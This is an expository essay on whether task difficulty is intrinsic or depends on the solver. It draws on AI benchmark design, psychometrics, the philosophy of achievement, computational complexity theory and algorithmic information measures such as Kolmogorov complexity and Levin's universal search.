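# Is task difficulty a property of the task or of the solver?

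## What it means to call a task difficult

The difficulty of a task usually means either how often attempts at it fail or how much time, effort or computation success takes. Examiners use difficulty to grade papers, computer scientists use it to classify problems, and developers of artificial intelligence use it to build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. People in these fields disagree about whether difficulty is a property of the task alone, as length is a property of a plank, or exists only in relation to a solver. A solver is the person, algorithm or trained model that attempts the task, together with its tools and time limit.

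Both ideas can appear in the same paper. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) advises people who write tasks for AI agents that work at a computer's command line. Such an agent consists of a language model and the software through which it acts. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it answers a question by producing one token after another. Bercovich writes that "there is a true measure of difficulty" and that task writers can only estimate it. But Bercovich also reports that trials on real models often contradict the writers' expectations. A model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, while a person would need days. An interactive text menu that people find straightforward can stall an agent. For example, GPT-5 tended to open a simple text editor called nano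 and then get stuck in it.

Bercovich treats such trials as the best available diagnostic of difficulty but does not define difficulty by them. This position is coherent if the authors' judgement and the models' results both reflect the same quantity. When the two disagree, one may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things.

### Finding a policy and applying it

A policy is the procedure a solver uses to do a task. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) separates the difficulty of generating a policy from the difficulty of applying one. Programming, evolution and learning can all generate policies. Researchers who test whether an animal can count want to know if it can acquire the procedure. Examiners who set an arithmetic exam assume that candidates already have a procedure for addition and test how well they carry it out. The two kinds of test are easy to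 confuse because both produce a score.

In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, researchers tested Talon, a bottlenose dolphin in the Florida Keys. Talon saw two boards with different numbers of dots and earned a reward for choosing the board with fewer. A program that counts the dots does this perfectly. Another program throws random points at each board and picks the board where fewer points land on a dot. In Hernández-Orallo's version of the task, where the dots vary in size, this second program chooses correctly 86.75% of the time with 100 points per board, 74.6% with ten and 57.5% with one. Many animal studies count 80% correct as success. By that standard the 100-point program can do the task and the ten-point program cannot, so nobody can say how difficult the task is before setting a pass mark.

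A solver that learns from examples must also choose among patterns, because any finite set of examples fits many of them. Its inductive bias is the set of assumptions that makes it prefer some patterns to others that fit equally well. Two learners with different inductive biases may need very different numbers of examples to reach the same policy, even if both need the same resources to run it.

A language model finds most of its procedures during training, but it can also find some while answering a question. Many models write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer, in which they may try one method, drop it and try another. Researchers often count the tokens in this text, called reasoning tokens, as a measure of the model's effort. Hernández-Orallo's framework allows for this trial and error, since a policy may itself be a search that tries several procedures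 and keeps the one that worked. One solver may therefore have to find a procedure that a better-prepared solver only has to apply.

### Single questions and the lookup table

In ordinary speech, a "difficult task" can mean long division in general or one particular division problem. Here, a task is a family of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, such as division, and an instance is one of those questions, such as 1252/626. Most people would call 6/3 an easier instance than 1252/626. Hernández-Orallo shows that this judgement has no basis if each question is considered on its own.

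Suppose a task consists of the single question 6/3. A program that prints "2" solves it. The same program solves a task consisting only of 1252/626, so the solutions to both tasks have the same length and take the same number of steps. A program can solve any single question with a fixed answer, or any short list of such questions, without calculating anything, by storing the answers in a lookup table.

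Storing the answers takes more space as the task includes more divisions. A table covering every division of one positive whole number below 10,000 by another needs almost 100 million entries, while a program for long division stays the same length however large the numbers are. For a task with many divisions, a policy that divides is therefore shorter than one that looks up answers, and it usually takes more steps on 1252/626 than on 6/3. The two questions differ in difficulty only when they are treated as instances of division.

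Somebody had to work out the stored answer, so the table hides the work of finding a policy. Counting that work still does not restore the difference between the two questions, because a solver that sees the correct answer after its first attempt needs only one trial to learn either answer. If a task with Talon's boards always showed the same pair, the solver would only have to remember one bit, left or right.

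Even within a single task, an instance's difficulty depends on the algorithm used to solve it. People find 13528/13528 easy because they use a shortcut: if the two numbers are equal, answer 1. A general division procedure may take more steps on it than on 1252/626. A solver with more shortcuts will find more instances easy. In the dots task, all pairs of boards are about equally easy for a program that counts, but for the program that throws random points, a pair becomes harder as the dark areas on the two boards become more alike. To address this, Hernández-Orallo proposes grading an instance by the least resource-intensive policies for the whole task that also cover that instance.

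Language models can act like lookup tables in practice, because their training data may include a benchmark question and its answer. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, point out that a memorised item becomes easier for reasons unrelated to the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. A correct answer to one familiar question is therefore weak evidence that the model has a policy for the task.

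### Likely failure and hard work

Even for one solver and one task, "difficult" can mean that success is unlikely or that it takes a lot of effort. In *On Being Difficult*, von Kriegstein (2019) distinguishes the two with a story about a dying boy who has one wish for each of his parents. He wants his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire from it. The father knows how to do this and will succeed if he puts in the hours of intense work it requires. The boy wants his mother to hit two home runs in her weekend softball game. She will probably fail, although trying will take no more effort than she would spend on the game anyway. Von Kriegstein calls the father's task hard and the mother's difficult.

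Effort does not always bring success. A violinist who already concentrates fully on a piece may play it worse by trying harder. Psychologists make a similar distinction. In *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Otto and colleagues treat the cost of mental effort and the experience of difficulty as closely related but distinct.

The two meanings also use different units. Hernández-Orallo measures the difficulty of a task as the binary logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable policy, so a value of 8 stands for 256 steps. No obvious rule connects that value to the difficulty of an instance expressed as a failure rate, such as 0.3. Similarly, a language model may answer two questions correctly every time but write ten times as many reasoning tokens for one as for the other. The questions are then equally easy by success rate but require very different amounts of effort.

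### Three positions

Children seem to learn three notions of difficulty in turn. Nicholls and Miller (1983), in *The Differentiation of the Concepts of Difficulty and Ability*, report that at the first level "hard" means only "hard for me". Later, children see that a jigsaw puzzle with more pieces is harder and demands more ability. At the most developed level, they judge difficulty by how other people perform. Adults who argue about difficulty defend refined versions of all three notions.

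One position takes difficulty to be intrinsic, defined without reference to any particular solver. A jigsaw's difficulty, for example, could be measured by counting its pieces, without watching anyone assemble it. This position also makes good sense of progress. Bercovich says that many tasks that seemed reasonable for the second edition of Terminal Bench, a benchmark for command-line agents, would be too easy now. On the intrinsic view, the agents improved while the tasks stayed the same. But it is hard to say which features of a task should count toward its difficulty. One might call 13528/13528 easy because it is so regular, but 13528 raised to the power 13528 is just as regular and, as Hernández-Orallo notes, no easier than any other exponentiation.

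A rival view holds that difficulty is a relation between task and solver. The philosopher Gwen Bradford defends it in *Achievement* (2015). According to von Kriegstein's account of the book, Bradford holds that nothing is difficult without qualification. Climbing Everest seems difficult for anyone only because speakers tacitly have humans in mind, and we can imagine an alien who would find it easy. Von Kriegstein accepts this but objects to Bradford's further claim that the only difficulty that matters for an achievement is difficulty for the person who does it. That claim would imply that the virtuoso Jascha Heifetz achieves nothing by playing Paganini's caprices, because he finds them easy, and that Lionel Messi's goals are no greater an achievement than those of an amateur who tries as hard as he does.

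Von Kriegstein therefore defines difficulty relative to a fixed solver. In this proposal, an activity is difficult to the degree that an adult with average capabilities would be likely to fail at it. The caprices then remain difficult whoever plays them. Benchmark designers do the same when they name a reference solver. Under Terminal Bench's rubric, which starts from what a human expert finds hard, a task is generally too easy if an average undergraduate could solve it in under a few days.

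When difficulty is measured against a fixed reference solver, it does not depend on who attempts the task, but it does depend on which reference is chosen. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had to specify a reference even for ratings of "objective" difficulty. It asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 for these ratings in two separate runs, one for a typical language model and one for a typical college graduate.

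Von Kriegstein leaves open what "average capabilities" means and which advantages belong to the solver. A rich person who buys an expensive car does nothing difficult, although the average person could not buy one, so wealth should not count in the way that talent does. There is a similar question about whether an AI agent's calculator or search engine is part of the solver. The definition above counts tools as part of the solver by convention, so an agent given different tools is a different solver.

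### A shared ordering without shared values

Bradford's alien example shows that the same climb can be easy for one solver and hard for another, but not that the alien would find a garden hill harder than Everest. Solvers might differ in how difficult they find every task and still agree on the difficulty ordering, the ranking of tasks from easiest to hardest. For example, if a student solves 90%, 50% and 10% of the instances in three tasks, and a professor solves 99%, 90% and 60%, they have different success rates on every task but the same ordering. If all solvers shared an ordering, much of the intrinsic view would hold, even if no task had a difficulty value independent of the solver.

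The order of difficulty is not always the same for people and language models. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports how 23 language models did on tasks that behavioural economists use to make people work in experiments. The models averaged 100% on addition but did poorly at counting the zeros in a large grid, although economists have traditionally considered addition more demanding. The table also includes Bercovich's example of the logs.

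| Task | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the zeros in a large grid | Less demanding visual search | Struggle |
| Adding three small numbers | Traditionally considered demanding | 100% correct on average |
| Cross-referencing a million lines of logs | Days of work | Seconds |

The task that people find easy is the one that gives the models trouble. The comparison is rough, because the column for people describes effort and the column for models mixes accuracy with speed. Most adults can add three small numbers correctly, for example, even if they find it tiresome. The result also depends on which solvers are compared. A model that could write and run a short counting program should have little trouble with the zeros.

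People and models can also disagree about which items within a single task are difficult. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, compared people's stated confidence in classifying images with the confidence of a trained image classifier. In a random sample of ten images, the classifier had low confidence on two for which people reported medium to high confidence. The sample shows that such cases exist but is far too small to establish how common they are. *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling linguistic data, suggests that a model may share people's broad pattern of easy and hard cases and still make different mistakes on specific instances.

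A language model may represent human-rated difficulty differently from difficulty measured by models' results. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes linear readouts that estimate a problem's difficulty from a language model's internal activity. The best readout's estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics problems, but the best correlation was 0.58 on another set of problems, whose difficulty scores came from models' attempts. The gap might come from differences between the two sets of problems or from noise in the model-based scores, so it does not prove that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for models.

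Krsteski and Meyer set out to measure "intrinsic difficulty" on a much larger scale. They fitted one number for each agent's ability and one for each task's difficulty, using the successes and failures of 497 agent configurations on 5,230 tasks. In their statistical model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between the two numbers, so the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. They acknowledge that the fitted difficulties may reflect agents' familiarity with a task, strict scoring, or the task being impossible to complete. In this report's terms, these difficulties are relative to a population of solvers.

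They then tried to predict how tasks rank within their benchmarks without running any agents. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, their full set of features scored 0.399 when the predictor had trained on tasks from the same benchmarks and 0.225 on benchmarks new to it. The length of the task's description alone scored about 0.1. Other features might predict the ranking better, so these low scores do not rule out an intrinsic ordering. But the most useful single kind of feature was the uncertainty of a language model's next-token predictions as it read another model's reasoning about the task, which already reflects how one solver responds.

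## Proofs about classes of problems

Test results describe only the solvers tested, so they can't rule out a better one. A mathematical proof can also cover solvers that nobody has built yet. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require, gives the intrinsic view its strongest support because it makes claims about all possible algorithms. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity*, Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that some functions are intrinsically harder to compute than others, just as some are impossible to compute on any machine.

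### Worst-case complexity

A problem in complexity theory is a task in the sense used here, usually one with infinitely many instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* introduces the subject with two problems about whole numbers. The first is to determine whether two numbers share a divisor greater than 1. Euclid's algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. This takes at most about five divisions per digit of the smaller number, so two 400-digit numbers need at most about 2,000. The second problem is to find a number's factors. The obvious method, trial division, tries every smaller number in turn, so each extra binary digit doubles the work. At one division per second, using this method on a prime with 60 binary digits would take longer than the age of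 the universe.

An algorithm's worst-case complexity is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of size n, written as a function of n. For problems about numbers, n is the number of digits. The complexity of a problem is the complexity of its best algorithm, and theorists look only at how fast the function grows, ignoring constant factors. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³. Most theorists accept P as a rough definition of what computers can solve in practice and consider problems intractable if the number of steps grows exponentially, such as 2ⁿ.

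One polynomial-time algorithm is enough to show that a problem is in P, but showing that a problem is not in P requires ruling out every such algorithm on every ordinary computer.

### Why the computer hardly matters

The number of steps depends on what counts as a step. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model, moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time, while an ordinary computer can jump anywhere in its memory. Levin (2020), in *Fundamentals of Computing*, compares how several models decide whether a string of n letters consists of one word written twice. The Turing machine takes about n² steps because it has to move back and forth between the two halves. A machine that can keep pointers to both halves takes about n. The exact count means little even for one kind of machine, because a version with a larger alphabet can combine several symbols into one and finish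 in a fraction of the steps.

Yet these machines can simulate one another with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps. A Turing machine can simulate an ordinary computer in about the cube of the original number of steps. For a one-tape machine that simulates a machine with several tapes, *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) gives the square of the original number. An algorithm that takes n² steps on an ordinary computer therefore takes at most about n⁶ on a Turing machine, which is still polynomial. A proof that no Turing machine can solve a problem in polynomial time thus applies to ordinary computers too. The same problems are in P on all these machines, although their order of difficulty within P may change from machine to machine.

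The Invariance Thesis is the general claim that all reasonable computers can simulate one another with only polynomial slowdown. Peter van Emde Boas, who formulated it, acknowledged that it is not a theorem, because "reasonable" has no fixed definition. In 1974 researchers found that one model of an ordinary computer, in which multiplication takes a single step, was as powerful as a machine with unlimited parallel processors. Theorists then stopped counting that model as a reasonable sequential computer.

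### Comparing problems by translation

A reduction is a fast procedure that translates each instance of a problem X into an instance of a problem Y with the same answer. Anyone with a fast method for Y then has a fast method for X. We can therefore conclude, without testing any solver, that Y is at least as hard as X, up to polynomial overhead, for every solver that can carry out the translation. Reductions come close to providing the shared difficulty ordering that the intrinsic view needs.

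Some problems can be proved hard without relying on an unproved assumption. One is deciding whether a given program stops within 2ⁿ steps, where n is the combined length of the program and its input. Running the program for that many steps gives the answer, and no method is much faster. If one were, a programmer could use it to write a program that predicts, well before reaching the limit, whether it will itself stop in time, and then does the opposite. The prediction would then be wrong, so no such method can exist.

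Levin turns this question into a game. One player claims that the computation stops in time and describes its final state. The other player repeatedly picks one detail and asks the first to describe what produced it a moment earlier. A false detail can only come from another false detail, so a perfect challenger can trace a false claim back to the start of the computation, where it contradicts the real input. Working out who wins such a game therefore takes exponential time. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved a similar result in 1981 for chess on n by n boards, and Robson did so for Go and checkers.

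Many practical problems, such as scheduling and route planning, have yes-or-no versions that belong to a class called NP. For problems in this class, every correct "yes" has a proof that a machine can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Checking a proposed choice is quick, but there are 2ⁿ choices for n variables. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every problem in NP can be translated into satisfiability in polynomial time. A problem in NP is called NP-complete if every problem in NP can be translated into it in this way, and in 1972 Richard Karp published a list of 21 NP-complete problems.

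The reductions connect problems that look unrelated. For example, the formula (p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (p or not q or not r) can be translated into a question about a network. Each bracket becomes a triangle whose corners are labelled with the bracket's three terms. Lines also connect every p to every "not p", and likewise for q and r. The question is whether one can pick three corners with no line between any two of them. Such a choice takes one term from each bracket and never both a term and its negation, so it gives a way to make the formula true. Here, one can pick p from the first and third triangles and q from the second.

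A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm in decades of searching, or proved that none exists. NP-complete problems are therefore intractable only if P differs from NP, as most theorists believe it does. If P equaled NP, all the reductions would still be correct, but satisfiability would no longer count as intractable. Chess on n-by-n boards is outside P whether or not P equals NP.

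### Problems with no fastest algorithm

The definition of a problem's complexity assumes that a best algorithm exists. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some computable problems have none. His theory covers any measure of resource use that meets two conditions. The measure must be defined for a run exactly when the run halts, and one must be able to check whether a run uses a given amount. Time and memory on any standard machine both qualify. By Blum's speed-up theorem, in Levin's version, there is a yes-or-no problem such that for any algorithm that solves it in t steps, another solves it in about log t steps. The same holds for the new algorithm, and so on without end.

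So the running time of the best algorithm does not define a difficulty for every computable problem. This matters less for ordinary tasks. Blum's problem is artificial, as *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) points out in a comparison of speed-up results. It must also take an enormous number of steps to solve. If an algorithm could solve it in 2ⁿ steps, two rounds of improvement would leave about log n steps, too few to read an input of n symbols. Satisfiability and n-by-n chess both have exponential-time algorithms, so they cannot allow endless speed-ups of this size. The argument does not rule out an endless series of smaller speed-ups.

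Even Blum's problem has a lower limit on running time. Levin explains that every computable yes-or-no problem has a boundary function, and that algorithms can achieve any well-behaved running time above the boundary and none below it. In Blum's case no algorithm reaches the boundary, just as every positive number is above zero but none is the smallest. A lower bound can therefore describe the difficulty of a problem that has no best algorithm.

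Another way to recover a best algorithm is to compare only a restricted set of programs. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a general algorithm that comes within a factor of five, plus lower-order terms, of the fastest provably correct program for any well-defined problem. It avoids the speed-up theorem by ignoring programs that have no proof of correctness. But "fastest" then means fastest among the programs that a chosen proof system can verify, so the definition again refers to a particular kind of solver.

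### Factoring and quantum computers

Factoring gives a more practical reason to doubt that difficulty is independent of the solver. The fastest known classical method, the number field sieve, is far faster than trial division, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits. Widely used encryption depends on factoring being slow. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would factor numbers in polynomial time on an ideal quantum computer.

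Cuffaro, in *Universality, Invariance, and the Foundations of Computational Complexity*, uses a box with one button and two states, 0 and 1, to illustrate how ordinary and quantum computers differ. In the ordinary version, each push is equally likely to flip the state or leave it alone, so the two states are still equally likely after two pushes. The quantum version gives the same even odds if someone looks after one push. But if nobody looks until after the second push, the state is certain to have flipped. Quantum theory assigns a complex number to each route the box could take to a state, and the numbers for the two routes back to the original state cancel out. Many quantum algorithms use cancellations of this kind.

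If no fast classical algorithm for factoring exists, the problem is intractable on classical computers and tractable on quantum ones. Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists, and Cuffaro notes that theorists are less sure of this than they are that P differs from NP, because factoring has internal structure that the number field sieve already exploits. Quantum computers would not make every hard problem easy, however. Grover's quantum algorithm can search 2^n candidates in about 2^(n/2) steps, which is still exponential and is the best possible if the candidates have no structure to exploit.

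Cuffaro concludes that there are at least two classes of reasonable machine, classical and quantum, and that machines within each class can simulate one another efficiently. A defender of intrinsic difficulty could reply that difficulty should be defined relative to the most powerful machine that physics allows. Cuffaro considers a quantum standard of this sort and finds that it doesn't make difficulty independent of machines in a satisfactory way, because every claim about difficulty would still implicitly refer to one. That objection is fair, but the reply preserves much of the intrinsic view, since difficulty would depend on the laws of physics and not on what any solver knows or how it was trained.

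### Pigeonholes and proof systems

Solvers can also differ in the rules they use to reason. By the pigeonhole principle, n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. We can express this in logic with a variable for each pair of pigeon and hole, which is true if that pigeon sits in that hole, and with statements that every pigeon has a hole and no two pigeons share one. For eleven pigeons and ten holes, this takes 110 variables and 561 short statements. The task is to prove that the statements cannot all be true.

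Many automated theorem provers use a rule called resolution, which derives "A or B" from "A or p" and "B or not p". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that any resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with at most one per hole, has a length at least exponential in n. Choosing the steps cleverly cannot help, because no short resolution proof exists.

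In a system called cutting planes, a solver treats true as 1 and false as 0 and reasons with inequalities. William Cook, Collette Coullard and György Turán showed in 1987 that this system has short proofs of the pigeonhole principle. Let a, b and c record whether each of three pigeons is in a certain hole. No two may share it, so a + b, b + c and a + c are each at most 1. Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≤ 3, so a + b + c is at most 1.5 and, being a whole number, at most 1. Further steps of this kind show that each hole contains at most one pigeon, however many pigeons there are. The n holes therefore contain at most n pigeons, which contradicts the requirement that all n + 1 be in holes. Samuel Buss showed in the same year that the standard axiom systems in logic textbooks also have polynomial-length proofs of the principle.

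The same formulas are thus hard for a solver confined to resolution and easy for one that can add inequalities. Haken's theorem proves that difficulty can depend on the solver, and theorists have proved similar limits for the transformer networks behind current language models.

The existence of hard formulas may still be independent of the solver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow that a proof system can have polynomial-length proofs for all logically valid formulas only if NP equals coNP. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have certificates that a machine can check quickly. Most theorists think the two classes differ. If they are right, every proof system has hard formulas, but these may differ from one system to another.

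### Single questions and short tests

None of these theorems ranks single instances by difficulty. Worst-case complexity describes how work grows with input size over an infinite family of instances, and a lookup table can answer any finite set of questions in a fixed number of steps. The theorem about n-by-n chess therefore has no consequence for standard chess, which has an enormous but finite number of positions. For the same reason, worst-case results don't apply to a benchmark of 500 questions.

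Growth rates are also a poor guide to small inputs. Cuffaro compares an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps with one that takes 2 to the power n/1000. Only the first is efficient by the usual criterion, but the second takes fewer steps for every n from 2 to about 24 million. Cuffaro adds that such growth rates are extremely rare in practice, but ordinary problems can also reverse the expected order when the inputs are short. The three-bracket formula above is an instance of an NP-complete problem, and a person can solve it by trying at most eight combinations of true and false. Multiplication has a polynomial-time algorithm, but multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications.

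NP-completeness also describes a problem's worst case. Istrate, in *Computational Complexity and Phase Transitions*, calls it "overly pessimistic" because most instances of many NP-complete problems are easy when generated at random in certain ways. One of Istrate's examples asks whether a network contains either a triangle or a large group of points with lines between every pair. The large groups make the problem NP-complete, although they hardly matter statistically. If a few exceptional instances can decide how theorists classify a whole problem, an examiner cannot use the classification to judge which of two exam questions is harder.

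## Difficulty as description length and search effort

Algorithmic information theory applies to single finite objects, unlike worst-case complexity. It measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the theory independently in the 1960s. Researchers have since used it to define measures of difficulty that depend on which programs could do a task, not on who attempts it.

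### The shortest program

The description length of a string of symbols, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a small K because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

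Which program is shortest depends on the programming language. Theorists therefore choose a reference machine, a universal computer that can run programs written for any other machine if it has an interpreter for them. Suppose machine V can print a string with a 500-bit program, and an interpreter for V's programs takes 300 bits on machine U. Then U can print the string with 800 bits, the interpreter followed by V's program. The interpreter is the same whatever the string, and another interpreter does the same job in the opposite direction. Changing the reference machine therefore changes K by at most a constant c, which depends on the two machines but not on the string x:

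|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This result is called the invariance theorem, and it is the main reason to regard K as a property of the string.

Hernández-Orallo extends K to tasks by defining it as the length of the shortest policy that does the task well enough. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) proves that this measure limits what a solver can do. A policy that is 80 bits long must fail every task with a K above 80, because its success would make the task's K at most 80. The limit applies to every possible solver, but it only restricts small ones. A language model with a billion 16-bit parameters may take 16 billion bits to write down, so the limit doesn't rule out its success on any ordinary test question.

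K has two drawbacks as a measure of difficulty. No program can compute it for every string, because some candidate programs run forever and no general method can identify them. K also does not account for running time. The shortest policy for adding two numbers may be to count up from the first number one step at a time, which takes too long for large numbers. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but it would never finish in practice.

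### Levin's universal search

Levin's measure, Kt, accounts for running time by adding a program's length in bits to the binary logarithm of the number of steps it takes. The Kt of a string or task is the smallest such total for any program that produces or solves it. The measure comes from a search method that Levin published in 1973, in the same paper as his work on NP-completeness. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty*, quotes Solomonoff's complaint that few people appreciated the search result's importance, partly because Levin had not suggested a proof.

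A solver that can recognise a correct answer but has no method for producing one can try programs in order of length. If it ran each program to completion, it would get stuck on the first one that never stops, so Levin's search gives each program a limited number of steps and raises the limit in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program of up to i bits and allows a program of L bits 2^(i−L) steps, including the time to check its output. In phase 5, for example, a 5-bit program gets one step, a 4-bit program two and a 2-bit program eight. If no program succeeds, phase 6 restarts them all with twice as many steps each.

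A program of L bits that needs S steps can finish once its allowance of 2^(i−L) steps reaches S, in phase L + log S (all logarithms here are binary). A 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps therefore succeeds by phase 20. To limit the number of steps in each phase, the search uses a code in which no program forms the beginning of another. This allows fewer programs, so their allowances in phase i add up to at most 2^i steps. That limit doubles with each phase, so the first 20 phases together take fewer than 2^21 steps, or about two million.

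In general, there are roughly 2^L programs to try, and each may use about S steps, so finding the program takes at most about 2^L × S steps. The logarithm of this product is L + log S, the quantity that Kt minimises. Adding one bit to the program doubles this bound, and so does doubling the program's running time.

Kt thus measures how hard it is for a solver that searches blindly to find a policy. A solver that can learn from hints may need far fewer steps. For problems whose answers are easy to check, Levin's search is slower than the best program by at most a constant factor, but that factor is more than 10^30 when the best program is 100 bits long.

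### Grading a task by its cheapest policy

Levin's search stops when a program prints the right answer. A single right answer proves little in a task like Talon's, where a policy that always chooses the left board is right half the time. *Stochastic Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) therefore adapts the search to tasks that have many instances and involve chance.

The adaptation starts from a policy's average score on the task, which lies between 0 and 1. If the tolerance is ε, a policy is acceptable when its average score is at least 1 − ε. A policy of L bits that takes S steps per trial on average costs L + log S, and the difficulty of the task is the lowest cost of any acceptable policy:

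Kt(task) = the minimum of L + log S over all policies that score at least 1 − ε

The tolerance can change which acceptable policy takes the least effort. In the dots task, always choosing left is acceptable with a tolerance ε of 0.5. At the usual standard of 80% correct, ε is 0.2, and Hernández-Orallo suggests that sampling random points on each board may take the least effort. With 50 points per board, this method scores 84.95%. More points improve the score only up to a limit, because the method compares how dark the boards are, and a board with fewer dots can be darker if its dots are large. A strict enough tolerance therefore requires a policy that counts the dots or does something equivalent. The difficulty rises in jumps as the tolerance shrinks.

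Difficulty also depends on the number of trials. Suppose a task always asks for the same long text and shows the text after each attempt. With only one trial, an acceptable policy must contain the text, perhaps in compressed form. With many trials, a policy can repeat the text shown after the previous attempt, and the length of this policy doesn't depend on the length of the text. For a very short text, a policy that stores the text is still shorter.

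Unlimited trials would make the measure almost useless. A program could spend millions of trials testing every possible policy and then use the best one forever. Its early failures would not affect an average over infinitely many trials, so the program would be acceptable for any task with a policy it could find. K for those tasks could then never exceed the program's length. Hernández-Orallo therefore uses a finite number of trials, so that failures during learning lower a policy's average.

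The search also needs enough trials to confirm that a policy is good. Hernández-Orallo estimates this number as z² × V/m², where V is the variance of the policy's scores, m is the margin by which its average exceeds the pass mark, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For example, a policy that scores 0 or 1 with equal probability has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Confirming that it beats a pass mark of 0.4 takes about 96 trials, and a pass mark of 0.45 raises this to about 384. If the policy's average equals the pass mark, no number of trials is enough.

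The full measure of difficulty adds the logarithm of this number to L + log S. In the example, the higher pass mark adds two bits, although the policy is the same. If the policy is 10 bits long and takes 200 steps per trial, the difficulty rises from 24.2 to 26.2 bits.

### Instances and shortcuts

The same approach can measure the difficulty of a single instance. For the whole task, one varies the tolerance from loose to strict and lists the acceptable policy that requires the least effort at each level. The instance's difficulty is the least effort required by any listed policy that handles it. A program that only stores the answer to one question is not on the list, because it does badly on the rest of the task.

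For example, Hernández-Orallo explains why the letter series aaaaaaa is easier to continue than aacaeag. At a loose tolerance, the simplest acceptable policy might only recognise series that move through the alphabet in regular steps. It can continue the first series but not the second, which alternates between a fixed letter and a moving one and so needs a more complex policy. An instance is difficult in this sense if it doesn't fit the simple rules that work for most of the task.

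Sums with a zero show the same thing for addition. If such sums are common enough, the simplest policy that meets some loose tolerance will be to return the larger of the two numbers. This policy gets 0 + 7 right and 234 + 998 wrong, so the first sum is easier. Removing every sum with a zero would leave addition as difficult as before, because the solver would still need the general procedure.

These gradings of addition and the dots task don't use results from any group of people or animals, and Hernández-Orallo chose the dots task partly to show that tasks can be graded without them. But the gradings aren't numerical. Hernández-Orallo names the kinds of policy that are likely to require the least search effort, and acknowledges that identifying the policy that actually requires the least is the hardest part of estimating difficulty.

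The definition for instances also gives an odd result in tasks with two choices. If "always left" is the easiest policy to find at a loose tolerance, every pair of boards for which left is correct gets the lowest possible difficulty, while its mirror image may get a much higher one. Admitting "always right" on equal terms makes every pair trivial. Hernández-Orallo notes that some instances may have no difficulty value, because the list may contain no policy that covers them, and does not present any of the definitions as final.

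In 1994, Pekka Orponen and colleagues described another measure, instance complexity, which applies to yes-or-no questions. It is the length of the shortest program that answers the instance correctly within a time limit and never answers any other instance wrongly. The program may reply "don't know" to any other instance. For example, a program for checking whether one number divides another exactly could answer "yes" if the two numbers are equal and "don't know" otherwise. This program is short and never wrong, so the pair 13528 and 13528 has a low instance complexity.

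This measure connects single instances with worst-case complexity. If a problem is in P, the same polynomial-time program works for every instance, so instance complexity never exceeds the length of that program. Conversely, if programs below some fixed length can handle every instance within a polynomial time limit, the problem is in P. There are only finitely many such programs, and running all the ones that never err solves every instance in polynomial time. The problems outside P are therefore exactly those whose instances need longer and longer programs.

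### Letter series and IQ tests

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used this kind of measure in the C-test, which they introduced in 1998. Test-takers continue series of letters, which the designers graded by Levin's Kt before anyone took the test. One series with a difficulty of 9 begins a, d, g, j, and the next letter is m. Another, with a difficulty of 12, begins a, a, z, c, y, e, x. It alternates between a series that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) and one that skips every other letter going forwards (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

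In preliminary experiments, people's success on a series correlated with its computed difficulty, even though the calculation used no human data. Their results also correlated with their scores on an IQ test. Hernández-Orallo plots results for difficulties from 7 to 14 but describes the range in the text as 1 to 8, so it is unclear at what difficulty people began to fail. Psychologists have made similar comparisons using Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest logical formula that defines a concept.

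The correlation does not show that people look for the shortest program. Longer programs usually generate series with more parts to keep track of, and people might find such series hard for that reason alone. The difficulty of a series also depends on whether the solver has the knowledge that the test's designers assume. Someone who could tell the letters apart but had never learned alphabetical order would see no pattern in a, d, g, j, but would still find a, a, a, a easy.

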